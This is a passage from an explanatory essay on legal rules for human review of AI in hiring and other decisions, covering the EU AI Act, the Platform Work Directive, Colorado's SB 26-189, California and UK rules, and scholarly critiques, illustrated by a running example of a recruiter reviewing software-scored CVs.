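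An overseer can understand a system's limits only if somebody can describe them. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions that a builder of recruitment software should answer. They considered software that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The builder is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. The employer then knows even less, and the recruiter may have no way to learn, for example, that the model struggles with old job titles.

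These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in these decisions.

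### Reviewers with protection from dismissal

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed European rules on human review of decisions about workers. It covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. It must correct or compensate for a decision that infringed the worker's rights.

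The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems and to evaluate, at least every two years, how the systems' decisions affect workers. Such an evaluation can reveal errors that nobody would notice in a single file, as staff in Michigan did when they saw that their system was finding fraud too often.

Staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses fear of supervisors, a cause of nominal review that training can't remove and that critics suspected among Polish job-centre clerks. It might have less effect on people like the bankers and HR professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre, who saw their role as representing their employer.

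Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a courier generally can't rely on the directive itself in a lawsuit against a private platform, but she can still rely on Article 22. National courts must also interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) can cover an AI system even when the firm using it says a human made the decision. From 1 January 2027, the law applies to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, public benefits and some other services. It covers a system whose output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

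The state's Attorney General had to write rules to put the law into practice, and adopted them on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If an employer reviews a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision.

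According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft applied the presumption only if the decision was also consistent with the output. In the adopted version, as Staney describes it, seeing the output is enough for the presumption to apply, and the employer can use the fact that the decision departed from the output to rebut it.

The employer can also offer evidence that the person who decided

- made an independent review of substantial information other than the output
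- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had the relevant expertise.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The rules presume that the score influenced her because she saw it while deciding. She can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of her own review, but not if she hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

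In one afternoon, the logistics firm's recruiter read 30 CVs properly and, for the other 170 applicants, read a summary written by the same software that produced the score. If she kept notes on the 30, the firm might rebut the presumption for those applicants. Assuming she spent five minutes on each of their CVs, she had 90 minutes left for the other 170, or about 32 seconds each. For the 170, the firm could show that she had authority and perhaps expertise, but it couldn't show an independent review, and the short time she spent would count against it.

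Asking whether the reviewer has time, authority and information beyond the AI's advice is a better test than asking whether a human made the final decision, because reviewers lacked these things in many of the known failures. But a reviewer can meet this test and still miss errors. The Boston consultants had time, expertise and the interview notes, yet GPT-4 misled some of them.

Counting departures from the AI's output as evidence of real review could do harm. An employer that wants its records to look good may tell its recruiters that it likes to see some disagreement. The freelancers in Almog's study responded to that kind of pressure by rejecting more of the AI's answers, but they got no better at choosing which to reject.

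### What happens when the employer rebuts the presumption

Rebutting the presumption takes the system's part in the decision outside the law, so the employer doesn't owe the applicant an explanation or a second look under it, even if the decision was wrong or unfair. Suppose the chargehand had been in the top 30, and the recruiter had read his CV carefully but rejected him because she didn't know what a chargehand was. He could then have fewer rights than he had after the careless rejection. The law treats a good first review as a substitute for an appeal, which makes sense only if good first reviews leave few errors.

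A second gap is that the law excludes the use of AI to summarise or organise information for human review, as long as the system doesn't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If the firm switched off its scores and kept the three-line summaries, it could argue that the law no longer applied. The chargehand's lawyer could reply that "no supervisory experience" is a damaging inference about him. A false summary can mislead a reader who doesn't open the CV as easily as a low score can, yet the exclusion seems to be based on the assumption that a summary leaves the judgement to the reader.

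### Explanations, corrections and second looks

When a covered system contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then ask for more information, for instructions on correcting false data and for a human review. Staney lists the deadlines set by the adopted rules. The last column below assumes that the employer sends its explanation on the last permitted day, that the applicant makes both requests that day and that the employer's deadline is counted from that day.

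| Step | Employer's deadline | Latest day after the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | 30 days | 30 |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days | 40 |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days | 45 |
| Complete the human review | 45 days | 75 |

The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment from a lenders' group, welcomed similar response times in the August draft because they matched those in California's privacy law. These times suit lending better than hiring. A bank can still grant a loan after 75 days, although the borrower may have needed it sooner. The logistics firm will probably have filled the shift supervisor job by then.

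The explanation may help the chargehand more than the review does. His original letter said only that other candidates had more closely matching experience. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required specific reasons and did not allow a vague reference to the employer's internal standards. If a score was one of the main reasons, the employer also had to disclose it. He is the only person in the process who is certain to know that he ran a night shift for five years, so he would have seen the mistake at once in a letter that said "no supervisory experience; score 38".

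He could ask the firm to correct that statement but not the score of 38, because the law lets people correct factual errors in the data used, not opinions, predictions or scores. In effect, the right covers errors that a document can prove. If the software had interpreted his job title correctly and still scored him at 38, he would have had nothing to correct and could only have asked for a review.

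The law requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and the training to conduct the review. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". They must also know what the system is for, its limits, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. According to Staney, the adopted rules add that AI may not assist in the review, so the chargehand's reviewer couldn't ask the software for another summary.

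This should work in his case, because the CV is available and the reviewer can see from his objection which line to check. It would have worked less well in Michigan, where many files contained no weekly wages, unless "available" evidence includes what a reviewer could learn by phoning the employer. The ban on defaulting to the output is also hard to enforce using records of whether reviewers agreed with it, because a reviewer who thinks carefully about a correct output will agree with it too.

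An employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a firm interviews ten of its 200 applicants, 19 of the other 190 ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take more than six hours, one and a half times as long as the recruiter had for the original task. A firm that bought the software to save those hours has a strong motive to say that the reviews are not commercially reasonable.

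### Whether Colorado can enforce the rules

Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

It is less clear whether that order covers the law that replaced Colorado's original AI law of 2024. KPA, a workplace-compliance company, dates the order to 27 April 2026 and describes it as blocking the original law. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, which KPA says overtook the lawsuit's immediate practical effect. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended in October, but noted that xAI had challenged the earlier law. An employer that relied on the order to ignore the new law would therefore be taking a risk.

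Even without the order, enforcement will be mild at first. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the Attorney General must give a business 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking the business to court. The law also gives applicants no new right to sue. The Attorney General's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this statement doesn't bind the office in the future and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations.

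### Different thresholds in California and the United Kingdom

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but human review can exempt a system from them more easily. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states. California covers a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system doesn't meet that test if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on that basis.

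The logistics firm's treatment of its top 30 applicants would probably meet that test and fall outside California's rules. In Colorado the firm would start out covered, because the recruiter saw the scores. For the batch of 170, both states' rules would probably cover the firm, though California's apply only if it is large enough.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The EU leaves that definition to guidelines and courts. Anyone who applies the UK test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, so a recruiter who had read only a profile would struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful.

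### Green's objection

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. Some of the policies restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted on human discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. As a result, the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt by reassuring the public without fixing the flaws. They also let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to notice the flaws.

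The first step of this argument doesn't hold for all review. People checking company reports caught most garbled figures but did badly on errors that took specialist knowledge to spot, and most laws don't distinguish between these kinds of error. But Green's point about the burden of proof is hard to answer, because legislators have required oversight in hiring and lending without evidence that it catches the errors that matter there.

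It is harder to establish whether oversight rules help flawed systems spread. The veterans' department's contract tool fits Green's account, since the tool's developer answered criticism by saying that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software don't fit it well. Officials expected to save money by taking people out of the process, and a rule requiring a competent reviewer might have made both schemes too expensive to run.

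Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. An employer could gather some of this evidence by planting errors in the AI's advice and checking whether reviewers catch them, though few employers would want to publish the results.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the way blame for an accident can fall on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator who absorbs the blame can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with a confusing control room. Similarly,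 if the chargehand's rejection came to light, it would carry the name of the recruiter rather than that of the manager who gave her four hours to review 200 applications.

Newer laws partly protect human reviewers. Colorado's rules require the employer to show that the reviewer had enough time and authority, so evidence that a recruiter was rushed counts against the firm. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who override the system. Neither helps a reviewer who had enough time and authority but still missed the error. She may even be blamed more, because under the law she was equipped to find it.

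### Review as a right

Most of the evidence about human review concerns how well it controls errors. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Others include giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects and making someone answerable for it. On this view, people are owed a hearing about a serious decision even if hearings don't make decisions more accurate on average.

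This is a good reply to Green, but it supports much less human involvement than most firms claim to have. When the recruiter clicked on 170 names, the chargehand got no reasons and no hearing, and he couldn't have found out who was answerable. A right to review protects him only if he can use it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough and that people must be able to find out the grounds for a decision, investigate what may be wrong with them and raise an objection that matters.

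Giving people reasons and a hearing can also bring in information that no reviewer inside the firm has. The chargehand only needs to read the words "no supervisory experience" and write back, which doesn't require him to judge applicants better than the software does. This advantage disappears when the people affected don't reply, and appeals settled only about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases. It also shrinks when people have to supply old evidence to win, as Robodebt's recipients did.

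In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better, because human decisions can be just as opaque and biased. An applicant might well prefer a system that is right 95% of the time to a courteous official who is right 80% of the time. But the two rights are compatible, since a lender could let an accurate model decide and still have to give a refused borrower the reasons and access to a person who can correct the file.

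A sympathetic hearing can also mislead people. Psychologists such as Tom Tyler have found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they feel that someone listened to them. This is a benefit when the decision was right, but if it was wrong and the listener had no power to change it, the hearing only makes the person less likely to challenge the decision.

Controlling errors and giving applicants a right to review call for different arrangements. The fact-checking trials supported reducing errors by letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and giving people the rest. Treating review as a right would mean telling each rejected applicant the real reason and having a competent person answer those who object. A firm could do both by letting its software reject some applicants, telling them that software made the decision, and having the recruiter handle the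 uncertain cases and the objections.

If the firm admits that software alone rejected the 170 applicants, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and the firm must show that the automated decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicants' explicit consent. If it records a human decision instead, it doesn't have to show any of this unless someone challenges the record. The rejected applicants have the most reason to do so, but they can't tell from their letters how the firm made the decision.
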